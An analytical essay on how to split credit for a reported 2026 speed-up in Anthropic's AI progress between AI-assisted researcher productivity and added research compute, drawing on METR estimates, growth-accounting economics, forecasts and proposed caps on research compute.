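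Code quality matters more. AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have worse consequences, and allowing for this lowered Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In an early-2025 trial at METR, ten developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the true increase in code output is 4.4-fold and the uplift is only about 2. Researchers also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams the dependencies between all the tasks in a project.

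But AI probably helps with more than code. If it also made the rest of the job 30% faster, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settled on about 2.5 for the effect of coding agents alone and thought a figure below 2 was unlikely.

An uplift of 2.5 would fit Tadepalli's model surprisingly well. If software progress is also 2.5 times as fast, *x* is 1, as it would be if R&D compute had grown in proportion to labour and nothing else had changed. But AI would then account for 55% of the acceleration, which is slightly too high for Tadepalli's headline claim. Its share would be 42% with an uplift of 2 and 70% with an uplift of 3.2.

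### Matching the periods

*K* and *a* have to compare the same two periods, but these figures do not quite do that. Kwa compared 2026 with 2021–2024, while METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI. If that help had made them 20% faster on average, the relevant uplift would be 2.1 instead of 2.5, and AI's share would fall to 44%, which is also the figure Tadepalli's argument gives.

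Uplift was also rising quickly. Kwa puts code per person at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Taking square roots, as in the basic estimate, gives uplifts of 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8. A simple extrapolation to the end of June puts code per person at more than ten times the old level and uplift above 3.

Faster research takes a while to show up in test scores, though, because a lab has to train a model that uses the new methods. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of short posts on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) guesses that improvements to pretraining take perhaps three to six months to appear. If so, the models METR assessed in October reflect how productive researchers were in the spring and early summer, and Kwa's estimate is from about the right time. Any extra uplift from the newest internal models would mostly affect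 models that Anthropic had not yet finished.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial can estimate what researchers would have achieved without AI, which counting code cannot do. In METR's first trial, with data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer with AI tools, though they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

AI tools have improved a lot since then, but METR has found it hard to repeat the trial. It began a second experiment in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., February 2026) explains why METR did not trust the results. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are presumably the least willing to give it up, so the trial probably understated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay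 from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. And when developers run several AI agents at once, it is hard to tell how long any one task took.

Studies can avoid the refusals by letting everyone use AI and varying which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, describes a pilot that randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Claude models. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means giving an already trained model some further training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

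Because the task was fixed, nobody could shift towards work that suited the AI. But it was a single task with a clear numerical goal, the kind on which AI tends to do best. The pilot also measured the gain from one model to the next, so the full uplift would be 1.8 times the uplift from Opus 4.6.

Greenblatt gave a rough figure for that in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a list of best guesses about the start of April. Greenblatt thought AI tools were then as useful to Anthropic and OpenAI as having engineers who did everything 1.6 times as fast. Multiplying 1.6 by 1.8 gives 2.9. This is closer to an upper estimate for research as a whole, since Greenblatt's figure and the pilot's task both cover only engineering.

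Anthropic's own estimate of its overall speed-up implies a similar number. According to Mowshowitz, the company put it at 1.5 or more in the technical document for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. If better methods account for two thirds of progress, an overall speed-up of 1.5 requires software progress to be 1.75 times as fast. Without extra compute, that requires an uplift of about 2.8.

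Three different starting points lead to an uplift between 2.5 and 2.9, and to a share for AI of 55% to 64% if *a* is 2.5. I would not give their close agreement much weight, because two of them rely on Greenblatt's judgment and the third on a guess about how researchers spend their time.

### Why self-reports run high

Anthropic's staff give much larger figures when asked about their own work. In November 2025, power users of Opus 4.5 reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. Hjalmar Wijk suspected that these figures were inflated, in comments reposted by the LessWrong user wunan. Kwa reports that the median in Anthropic's survey was 4 by March 2026. In November, Cotra wrote that staff were informally claiming about 12 from the company's internal models.

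If researchers are working twelve times as fast, extra compute isn't needed to explain the speedup. Their productivity alone would make software progress 3.9 times as fast and Anthropic's overall pace about 2.9 times the old one, near the top of what METR considered possible. If R&D compute had also risen twelvefold above its trend, software progress would be twelve times as fast and the overall pace more than eight times the old one, far above anything METR's publications suggest.

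The table gives AI's share of the acceleration for several values of *K* and *a*. A share above 100% means that faster researchers alone would have produced more acceleration than actually occurred.

| Researcher uplift | Share if *a* = 2 | Share if *a* = 2.5 | Share if *a* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 55% | 42% | 35% |
| 2.5× | 73% | 55% | 46% |
| 2.9× | 84% | 64% | 53% |
| 4× | 110% | 83% | 69% |
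| 12× | 197% | 149% | 124% |

There are good reasons to think 12 is too high. Greenblatt argues that people naturally ask how long their current work would take without AI, but AI has changed what work they do. Imagine a researcher who used to spend 20 hours a week writing one analysis tool and 20 hours on everything else. With AI, the researcher writes ten tools in the same 20 hours. Without AI, that week's work would take 220 hours instead of 40, so the researcher might report a speed-up of 5.5. But if the ten tools together are only twice as useful as the one, Kwa's formula gives an uplift of about 1.4.

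Greenblatt thought the true engineering speed-up in April was 1.6, but that people might have answered this question with anything from 3 to 20. The code was also sloppier, and more often nobody understood well how it worked.

In a May survey of people who use AI at work, METR (2026) tried to address this by asking separately about speed (how long tasks take) and value (what the respondent's team or managers would find useful). Anthropic's earlier surveys were smaller and less detailed. METR reviewed the one in the company's February Risk Report, objected to its wording and coarse questions, and pointed out that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

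Still, the staff's estimate of 12 would have to be more than five times too high to support Tadepalli's headline, because AI's share falls below half only at an uplift under 2.3. Errors that large are within the range Greenblatt described. If staff overstated their uplift only threefold, the true figure would be 4, and R&D compute would need to be 1.4 times its old trend to explain a 2.5-fold acceleration.

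### How Cotra arrives at tenfold

Cotra worked backwards from METR's estimate to get an uplift of about 10, squaring a two- to threefold acceleration of software progress to get 4 to 9 and then raising the result because improvements get harder to find. Cotra noted that this "lines up surprisingly well" with the 12 the staff reported, but it is not a second measurement that supports their figure.

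This calculation can't show whether compute contributed, because it assumes that R&D compute grew no faster than before, which Tadepalli disputes. The only independent support for such a high uplift is the staff's estimate. If the staff exaggerate as much as Greenblatt expects, the close match with Cotra's figure of 10 is partly a coincidence.

### When improvements get harder to find

The growing difficulty of research also affects the cross-check. The formula for *x* applies at the moment a lab speeds up. After some months at the faster pace, the lab needs more labour or compute than the formula gives, because it has reached harder problems sooner.

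How much more depends on how fast difficulty rises, which nobody has measured at Anthropic. In the earlier example, where labour doubled and R&D compute quadrupled every year, difficulty rose 2.7-fold a year at the old pace of progress. At that rate, a lab whose software progress had been 2.5 times as fast for three months would need combined inputs 3.6 times their old trend to sustain that pace. If only labour rose above its trend, the uplift would have to be 10.5, close to Cotra's figure. If compute rose above its trend by the same factor as labour, an uplift of 3.6 would be enough. After six months, the required uplifts would be 21 and 5.3.

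Compute could therefore play a large role even with an uplift of 12. After half a year at the faster pace, labour alone would no longer be enough to sustain that pace, and R&D compute would have to be about twice the level its old trend would have reached.

The lower estimates of uplift would require a large increase in compute. With an uplift of 2.5, a lab would need nearly six times its usual R&D compute after only three months of software progress at 2.5 times the earlier pace. Anthropic's total compute seems to have grown only slightly faster than before, if at all, so an increase of that size in compute for experiments is hard to believe. An uplift of 2.5 therefore doesn't fit well with several months at that pace, unless improvements had also become easier to find.

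The acceleration may be smaller or more recent than METR's central estimate suggests. After redrawing METR's graph with several other trend lines, dprkay thought that Anthropic's pace was probably about 1.5 times its earlier pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice that earlier pace. In one version, which allowed for a single jump when Mythos arrived, progress afterwards was 1.63 times as fast as before.

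At an overall pace of 1.5, compute has much less to explain. Software progress would be 1.75 times as fast, and an uplift of 2.5 would account for 90% of that, before allowing for growing difficulty. R&D compute would need to be only about 13% above trend. At 1.4, METR's estimate when it included other developers' models, an uplift of 2.5 would be slightly more than enough to explain the speedup. The case for compute is therefore strongest if Anthropic doubled its pace and AI's effect on its researchers was modest.

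### What else could fill the gap

Factors other than compute could explain the part of the acceleration that faster researchers can't. dprkay points out that two of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quoted mentioned hiring, and that one of them considered it the biggest factor. The old trend already included hiring at the usual rate, but faster hiring would add labour without making anyone more productive. If Anthropic had gone from increasing its research staff by half each year to doubling it, after a year labour would be a third higher than on the old trend and software progress 17% faster. That would explain about a sixth of a 2.5-fold acceleration. Another researcher favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, described only as a "non-AI factor".

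The acceleration may also have come from progress getting easier. Davidson argues that anyone who accepts the acceleration but doubts that AI has helped researchers much should conclude that each unit of research effort now yields more. The same applies to anyone who thinks Anthropic's uplift was only 2 and then learns that its experiments had not grown faster than usual.

These alternatives limit what a measurement of uplift can show. If uplift were reliably measured at 4 or more, R&D compute would explain only a small part of the acceleration, unless growing difficulty had already greatly increased the uplift needed. A reliable measurement of 2 would rule out AI as the main direct cause if software progress is 2.5 times as fast, but someone would still have to check how much R&D compute had grown.

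### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind provides a partial comparison. It reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. In April, Greenblatt had guessed that its engineers were benefiting much less from AI than Anthropic's, because its models were considerably worse at coding and at working as agents, and the organisation probably used them less well.

If Greenblatt was right that AI had barely sped up Google DeepMind's researchers, the company's result fits both METR's account and Tadepalli's. Such a small speedup would not make progress much faster or give the company a new reason to buy chips. But Greenblatt also thought it possible that most of Google DeepMind's staff were using Anthropic's models under a compute deal, in which case their uplift could be much larger.

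An uplift of 2.5 should speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.4 even if R&D compute stays on trend, and by a factor of 2 if it keeps pace. If a lab had that much uplift but no acceleration, that would suggest that faster researchers achieve less without extra experiments than Greenblatt's formula implies. Checking for this would require a measurement of uplift and a record of experiment compute, both of which are missing for Anthropic. It would also require a common scale of progress, since a speed-up of 1.2 or 1.3 could easily go unnoticed on one lab's index and show up on another's.

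## Who gets the credit for compute bought because of AI?

Even if Anthropic published its researcher uplift and a monthly record of its experiment compute, METR and Tadepalli could agree on every figure and still credit AI with different percentages of the progress. Some of the chips that run experiments may be there only because AI made the researchers faster. An analyst could count the progress from those chips as an effect of either AI or compute.

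### Four combinations

If AI doubles a lab's labour and the lab doubles its R&D compute in response, Greenblatt's formula gives the pace of software progress with and without each change.

| | Old R&D compute | Doubled R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| With AI | 1.46 | 2.00 |

If AI had never helped the researchers, this lab would have had no reason to double its chips, and its pace would have stayed at 1.00 instead of rising to 2.00. The whole increase is therefore AI's total effect, which includes the results of decisions that people made because of AI.

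AI's direct effect is how much it raises the pace when the number of chips stays at its old level. The pace rises from 1.00 to 1.46, so AI gets credit for 46% of the increase. This is the useful figure for a lab that can't get more chips, whether because suppliers have sold out or the law forbids it.

If a lab already had the extra chips and its AI systems stopped working, its pace would fall from 2.00 to 1.37, a loss of 63% of the increase. If it lost the extra chips but kept the AI, its pace would fall to 1.46, a loss of 54% of the increase. The two losses add up to 117% because part of the increase requires both AI and the chips, and each calculation counts that part in full.

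Averaging AI's 46% and 63% avoids this double counting and gives AI about 55%, as in Tadepalli's split. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide profit among partners who earned more together than they could have separately. It is a reasonable way to share credit between two contributors, but it doesn't predict what would happen to any actual lab.

The average also gives half its weight to the case in which the lab doubles its chips before it gets AI. In Tadepalli's model, a sensible lab would not do that, because without AI the last of those chips would bring in only 68% of what it cost. Someone who wants to know what AI caused therefore has little reason to care about that case.

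None of these percentages accounts for the price of the chips. In the model, the lab keeps buying chips until the last one just breaks even, so the later purchases bring in little profit. After paying for compute, the lab would get about 84% of its financial gain from AI alone, and the extra chips would add the other 16%. Financially, the chips might therefore seem a modest improvement, even though they make research 37% faster.

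### One set of facts, two percentages

The same method can produce both METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% from a single set of facts. Suppose Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Suppose also that better methods accounted for two thirds of the old pace, training compute grew as usual, and Anthropic raised its R&D compute in step with a researcher uplift of about 1.9.

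| Situation | Anthropic's overall pace, relative to its old pace |
|---|---|
| Neither AI nor the compute it prompted | 1.20 |
| The added compute without AI | 1.50 |
| AI without the added compute | 1.58 |
| Both | 2.00 |

AI's total effect is to raise the pace from 1.20 to 2.00, which is 80% of the acceleration. With R&D compute held at its old trend, AI raises the pace from 1.20 to 1.58, or 38% of the acceleration. With the added compute already in place, AI raises it from 1.50 to 2.00, or 50%. The average of the last two shares is 44%. METR and Tadepalli could give AI different shares of the credit while agreeing on everything that happened at Anthropic.

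If METR's 80% is a direct effect, then by Greenblatt's exponents a full response in compute would contribute another 65%. AI and compute would together explain 145% of the acceleration, so something else would have to have slowed Anthropic down considerably. A direct effect of 80% is plausible only if Anthropic added much less compute than Tadepalli's model implies, or if labour matters much more than Greenblatt thinks.

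### What METR meant by "due to AI"

Tadepalli seems to have considered this possibility. According to Barlark, the post offers a charitable reading in which METR credited AI with the effects of extra R&D compute because that compute only became useful once AI had arrived. If that reading is right, the post splits METR's 80% into two parts rather than correcting it.

People ordinarily say an acceleration is "due to AI" if it would not have happened without AI, and this usage favours the charitable reading. Bot Mutiny's summary of METR's report also contrasts AI with "non-AI factors". If those are the only two categories, chips that a lab bought because of AI fit better under AI.

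In the interviews, the researcher who credited "claudification" for running many more experiments at once was already counting those experiments as an effect of Claude. If METR's evaluators relied on answers like this, the 80% could include the extra compute even though no one decided to include it.

On the other hand, when METR looked for causes, it treated faster growth in training compute as an alternative to AI. A lab might also enlarge its training runs because AI had given it better ideas to try, so anyone who counts training compute separately from AI could well count R&D compute separately too. Anthropic's safety threshold likewise contrasts AI with faster growth in compute. Lorica's statement that "AI assistance" accounts for about 80% also sounds a little more like a direct effect, though it is a paraphrase.

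METR's public statements are therefore compatible with the charitable reading but don't confirm it. The evaluators may not have chosen between the two meanings, since a guess of "perhaps about 80%" doesn't require a precise definition. Tadepalli has a fair criticism even if the charitable reading is correct, because many readers will take 80% as the amount AI adds by itself, and some will apply it to labs that can't buy more chips.

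### How economists credit machines

Economists faced the same problem when they tried to explain why countries grow richer. In standard growth accounting, which Robert Solow set out in 1957, they attribute part of the growth in an economy's output to more labour and part to more capital, such as machines and buildings. They attribute the rest to productivity, meaning that people get more out of the same labour and capital.

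But when productivity rises, factories make more of everything, including machines, and those machines then add to output. Standard growth accounting credits this extra output to capital, even though the extra machines would not exist if productivity had not risen.

In *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (1978), Hulten objected that this method tends to misstate the importance of productivity. Hulten wrote that, in explaining past growth, the additional machines and materials "must be recognized as having been the result of productivity change". From 1948 to 1966, US output grew by a little over 4% a year, and the standard method attributed 1.42 percentage points of that, or 34%, to productivity. In a 1975 paper, using the same data on output, labour and machines, Hulten added the growth from machines that higher productivity had made possible, which raised productivity's contribution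 to 2.67 points, or nearly 64%.

Hulten's correction multiplied productivity's contribution by about 1.9. Crediting AI with the compute it prompted raises its share of the joint contribution from 55% to 100%, a factor of about 1.8. The two numbers are close by coincidence, but in both cases an improvement makes it worthwhile to have more of another input, which then adds to the gain.

Hulten compares the two methods to two ways of describing a tax. The law may require shops to pay a sales tax, but if they raise their prices, their customers bear much of the cost. Both the shops' tax bills and the customers' losses are real, and which matters depends on the question being asked.

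In *The Neoclassical Revival in Growth Economics* (1997), Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare applied similar reasoning to differences between countries by comparing capital per unit of output instead of capital per worker. Suppose workers in one country each produce twice as much as workers in another and have twice as much machinery. If capital has an exponent of one third, the standard method attributes a factor of 1.26 to machinery and the remaining factor of 1.59 to productivity. But both countries have the same amount of machinery per unit of output, so Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare's method attributes the whole difference to productivity. Their method credits capital only when one country has more of it per unit of output than the other, for example because its government subsidises investment.

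They concluded that productivity was the main reason output per worker varied so much between countries. By analogy, METR could defend 80% by arguing that Anthropic's extra chips were a normal response to faster researchers. Tadepalli could defend 44% as standard growth accounting, which is still useful for working out how much each input contributed.

*Investment specific technological change and growth accounting*, a Bank of England paper, discusses a related dispute about how much US growth came from improvements in machines. Critics of the usual method said it severely understated these improvements. The paper argues that the critics' method is a special case of the usual one, and that results from one can be translated into the other. Translating between METR and Tadepalli is also possible, provided METR says which effect it meant.

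### AI is also a product of compute

The comparison with machines has a limit. Hulten's model treats improvements in technology as given, so it is natural to see productivity as the cause and additional machines as the result. At Anthropic, however, the AI that helps the researchers came from training runs and earlier experiments, which needed chips.

If AI deserves credit for the chips it led Anthropic to buy, then the chips Anthropic used earlier seem to deserve credit for the AI. Without the compute it used in 2024 and 2025, Anthropic would not have had Claude Opus 4.5 to help its researchers at the end of 2025.

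Growth economists have faced the same problem. Hulten's survey describes how they moved from simply dividing growth between capital and productivity to accounting for how the two affect each other. Chu, who studied China's economic growth, takes a weighted average of Solow's approach and a rival one that credits more to productivity. The weights depend on how much capital innovation uses. Epoch AI estimates that labs spend more on R&D compute than on staff, so AI research uses a lot of capital, which makes it hard to treat compute as merely a consequence of AI.

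The question is easier to answer if we pick a starting date, such as October 2025, and take the models and chips Anthropic had then as given, whatever produced them. AI's total effect over the following year is the difference between what Anthropic achieved and what it would have achieved if its researchers had either stopped using AI or kept only the AI help they had at the start. These two comparisons give different answers. METR's baseline fits the second better because researchers already had some help from AI during the earlier period.

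### Chips bought for other reasons

Neither way of counting should credit AI with chips that Anthropic would have bought anyway. Suppose AI doubles labour and the lab triples its R&D compute, making software progress 2.4 times as fast. Faster researchers justify doubling the compute, and the lab adds the rest because it has more money to spend. Measured in logarithms, AI's direct effect accounts for 44% of the acceleration, the compute that AI prompted for 36%, and the compute bought for other reasons for about 20%.

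This is almost exactly Tadepalli's split, with additional compute accounting for the unexplained 20%. On these figures, AI's total effect is 79% of the acceleration, and R&D compute as a whole accounts for 56%. The two shares add up to more than 100% because both include the compute bought because of AI.

An auditor could use Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare's ratio to detect compute bought for reasons other than AI. In this example, R&D compute is 3 times its old level and the pace is 2.4 times as fast, so the lab uses 25% more compute for each unit of progress. If the lab had bought more compute only because of AI, the ratio would not have changed. For Anthropic, an auditor would have to compare compute and pace with their old trends, because improvements keep getting harder to find, which would raise the ratio even without AI. A change in chip prices would also affect the ratio.

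Anthropic's fast-growing revenue is the most obvious of the other reasons. Customers pay for Claude because it is useful to them, and chips bought with their money are not evidence that Claude helped Anthropic's researchers.

AI may still have brought in some of that money by helping researchers build a better model, which attracted more customers, whose payments bought more chips for experiments. Counting this in AI's total effect would be consistent, but developing a model, selling it and buying chips with the proceeds takes time. Researchers were getting much less help from AI in 2025, when Anthropic did much of the work behind the models it sold in early 2026. So this loop probably explains little of the revenue from early 2026, but it could matter much more in 2027.

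If OpenAI releases better models sooner, Anthropic has more reason to buy compute for experiments, even if its own researchers are no faster. AI may have sped up OpenAI and so indirectly caused some of Anthropic's purchases. But METR was trying to find out how much AI had helped inside Anthropic, and chips bought to keep up with a rival don't measure that.

A company can also spend heavily for a short time. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute for one round of models. This would bring "future capabilities into the present", but the company could not sustain that rate of increase. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but Anthropic could have temporarily increased the compute used for experiments by postponing other work for a few months.

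Other labs' purchases give only a rough idea of what Anthropic would have bought without AI's help. You reports that compute spending grows about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. After one year, Anthropic would have a third more compute than if it had grown at OpenAI's rate. If its R&D compute were also a third higher, its software progress would be about 14% faster. But OpenAI's researchers use AI too, so its growth may already include chips bought because of AI. Anthropic's revenue could also explain the difference just as well as its researchers' speed.

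Anthropic's internal requests for chips would be better evidence. The chips count toward AI's total effect if research teams asked for them because Claude was writing experiments faster than the teams could run them, but not if executives had already approved them months earlier based on a sales forecast.

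## What would the answer change for forecasts and for limits on compute?

Davidson separates two conclusions that readers could draw from METR's assessment. The first is that AI will soon be able to do all AI research. The second is that progress will then keep speeding up until AI is superintelligent, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Davidson moved strongly towards the first conclusion but only moderately towards the second. The first depends on little more than METR's estimate of the pace of progress, while the second also depends on what produced that pace, including how much was due to chips.

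### A loop with three stages

Davidson describes a feedback loop in which better models do more research work, the extra labour raises total research effort, and the extra effort produces better models.

In the first stage, a moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a large rise in labour, so Davidson now thinks this stage is "much stronger" than before. The second stage depends on whether labour alone can achieve as much as labour and chips together. Davidson believed Anthropic had doubled its pace without faster growth in compute, but made only a minor update to this stage because a shortage of compute could set in later, which Davidson had always considered the most plausible version of the worry. The third stage looks a little stronger, since some recent progress came from AI becoming easier to improve.

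Tadepalli's argument mainly weakens the second stage. The table assumes that each round of improvement makes the next twice as hard to find. It uses Greenblatt's formula to compare the pace of software progress before and after one round, leaving out ordinary growth in staff and chips.

| Growth in effective labour per round | New pace if R&D compute stays fixed | New pace if R&D compute grows with labour |
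|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.73× | 1.0× |
| 3× | 0.91× | 1.5× |
| 4× | 1.07× | 2.0× |
| 6× | 1.34× | 3.0× |

Progress accelerates when the figure is above 1. For that to happen, better models must more than double the labour in each round if chips grow with labour, or multiply it by more than 3.5 if the number of chips is fixed. Between those two values, progress speeds up only while the lab keeps adding chips. Davidson asked whether the loop could accelerate "even holding compute fixed".

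Faster growth in R&D compute would also weaken the evidence for the first stage. If compute kept pace with labour, an uplift of 2.5 is enough to make software progress 2.5 times as fast, compared with 5.3 if compute stayed on trend. Better models would in that case have added much less labour than Davidson supposed.

Davidson argues that anyone who accepts the acceleration must raise their estimate of at least one stage. That doesn't follow if Anthropic's R&D compute grew faster for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an order it had placed long before. The extra chips would then have come from outside the loop, and all three stages could be as weak as a sceptic thought.

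Even a weak feedback loop could bring large changes. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even without any compounding, and he doesn't think society could handle that.

### From a faster pace to a date

Cotra went further than Davidson, writing the day after METR published its report that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra called the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

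The row for fourfold growth in labour shows how a forecast can become that short. A lab that already moves at twice its old pace makes what used to be a year's progress in six months. If each step of that size doubles the pace again, the next takes three months and the one after that six weeks. However many steps follow, the total never passes twelve months. With R&D compute fixed, each step makes the lab only 7% faster. The first three steps then take about 17 months instead of ten and a half, and the whole series takes more than seven years.

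These numbers are invented, and Cotra did not derive the extrapolation this way. But they show that a forecast of this kind depends heavily on whether chips increase along with labour, even when the measured starting pace is the same.

Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift assumed that R&D compute had grown no faster than before. If that assumption is right, Anthropic could still speed up by adding chips faster. A lab with an uplift of 5.3 and chips on their old trend makes software progress 2.5 times as fast as before. If it then adds enough chips to match the uplift, software progress becomes 5.3 times as fast. So if compute has contributed little so far, the next year's progress is harder to predict, and possibly faster.

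The AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was multiplying Anthropic's pace by 1.7. That put the company five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of an intelligence explosion. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of the group's forecasting model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

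Their main forecast concerns a "Superhuman AI Researcher". Roughly, a company has reached this point when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human team without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish author, previously gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

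Several of their methods barely depend on what caused the acceleration. The simplest assumes that Anthropic stays at its recent pace and extends the trend in "research taste", roughly how good AI is at choosing what to investigate. It gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the model. Extending the trend in Anthropic's own figures on automated research tasks gives late 2027, and extending staff's reports of their uplift gives mid-2028. If chips produced half of the recent speed-up, the first forecast would still hold as long as Anthropic kept adding chips at the new rate.

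The answer matters more for the group's full model, because that model includes the feedback from automation. Keeping only the simulated futures in which AI multiplies the pace by 1.7 in November 2026 gives a median date of February 2027. But the 1.7 includes whatever Anthropic's added chips contributed. In the earlier example that reconciled METR's 80% with Tadepalli's 44%, AI directly multiplied the pace by about 1.3. If the model assumes that R&D compute stayed on its usual trend, 1.3 is the better input. It is also the top of the range that, as Mowshowitz noted, Greenblatt had expected for this year. On Tadepalli's account, then, more of the forecasters' error may have been about chips, rather than AI, than they thought.

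In a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist proposes a cause that involves neither AI nor research compute. The comment points out that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models that year. Anthropic's models show no such break until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

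This explanation would account for why each company sped up once, by a similar factor, even though AI agents in 2024 were too weak to have helped OpenAI much. OpenAI's progress was roughly linear after it sped up. If Anthropic's is too, the company will stay at its new pace rather than keep accelerating, as Cotra's extrapolation has it doing. METR's view that AI is the main reason for the current pace counts against this explanation, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for that view. Another year of scores would help settle whether the explanation is right.

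### How long chips can keep up

A speed-up that depends on compute can continue as long as a lab can buy, rent or reassign more chips, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

Organizations other than Anthropic also still use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Combined with Epoch's figures for Anthropic, this implies that Anthropic was using about 6–8% of the world's AI compute.

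That leaves less room to grow than it seems. Suppose research used two thirds of Anthropic's compute, and its researchers became ten times as productive, which is Cotra's figure for uplift. For its R&D compute to keep pace, Anthropic would need about 40–55% of the world's AI compute for research alone, if its share would otherwise have stayed the same. OpenAI and Google would presumably want the same chips for the same reason. Although one lab can double its experiments by outbidding other users, a tenfold increase at all the leading labs would require the world to make many more chips.

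Expanding the supply of compute is slow. Companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, and Epoch AI thinks a sharp acceleration in production would require dramatic economic changes. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI guesses that each tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year between starting a project and using it. Its example was OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of compute and was expanding it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

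A lab that ran short of chips would still progress faster than it used to. Under Greenblatt's formula, further gains in labour would still help, but doubling labour would make software progress 46% faster instead of twice as fast. This returns to the question about the second stage, which is whether such gains are enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research. A lab could therefore speed up for a year or two by taking chips from other uses, then slow down while its AI systems were still getting better.

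### Caps on research compute

Tadepalli writes at the start of the post that the importance of chips "favors AI regulations that restrict R&D compute". Barlark reports that this refers to the AI Futures Project's proposals to limit the compute that companies use for research and training.

Suppose AI makes a lab's researchers four times as productive. Software progress becomes four times as fast if the lab's R&D compute also quadruples, but only 4^0.55, or 2.1, times as fast if a regulator freezes that compute at its old level. Greenblatt thinks better methods supply about two thirds of AI progress. If training runs keep growing as usual, overall progress would therefore be about 1.8 times as fast as before with the freeze and three times as fast without it.

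The freeze slows the lab considerably but doesn't stop the acceleration. To keep software progress at its original pace, the regulator would have to cut R&D compute to about 18% of its old level, and cut it again whenever AI made the researchers faster.

The AI Futures Project's proposals do involve cuts on that scale. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for US regulation:

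- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which regulators could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers;
- minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes;
- a limit on which models may do AI research, perhaps only those that finished training at least nine months earlier;
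- a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors.

The minimum shares would leave at most 5% of a company's compute for everything else, including research to make models more capable.

A later proposal by Dean and Larsen would limit that research directly, by having companies cap it at 15% of their compute from January 2027. They estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

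In their invented example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in this category. A 15% cap would cut that by more than three quarters. If experiments shrank in proportion and the researchers' effective labour stayed the same, software progress would fall to 52% of its former pace under Greenblatt's formula. If the share were 5%, the most that August's minimum shares would allow, progress would fall to about 32% of its former pace.

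The real slowdown could be larger. The cap also covers AI agents that work on capabilities, so a lab would have to fit much of its AI labour under the same cap as its experiments. If the cut reduced effective labour as much as experiment compute, software progress would fall to 23% of its former pace.

However, a cap on research's share of compute allows more research compute as the company grows. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. If its capacity also grew fourfold, 15% of next year's compute would equal 60% of this year's, nearly what the company in the example used for research before the cap. A fixed share would therefore set its research compute back by about a year, which happens to match Dean and Larsen's estimate of the delay. A longer delay would require lowering the share repeatedly or limiting the number of chips instead.

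Tadepalli's argument also matters for deciding which kind of compute to restrict. If a regulator only delays large training runs, researchers can keep finding better methods in smaller experiments. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the result a "software overhang", meaning improvements that nobody has yet used in a frontier model. Capabilities could jump when the regulator allowed a large training run, and China or others could steal the methods in the meantime. Limiting experiments slows the buildup of these unused improvements.

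But the case for such limits doesn't depend on AI's share of the past acceleration being below half. If auditors found that Anthropic's R&D compute had stayed exactly on its old trend, compute would explain none of the acceleration. Yet by Greenblatt's formula, cutting that compute to a quarter would still slow software progress by almost half. The effect of a cap depends on how much research would slow with fewer chips. The 0.45 in the formula represents that, and Greenblatt guessed it. The history of Anthropic's compute matters more for a freeze, because a freeze takes away only the chips the lab would otherwise have added.

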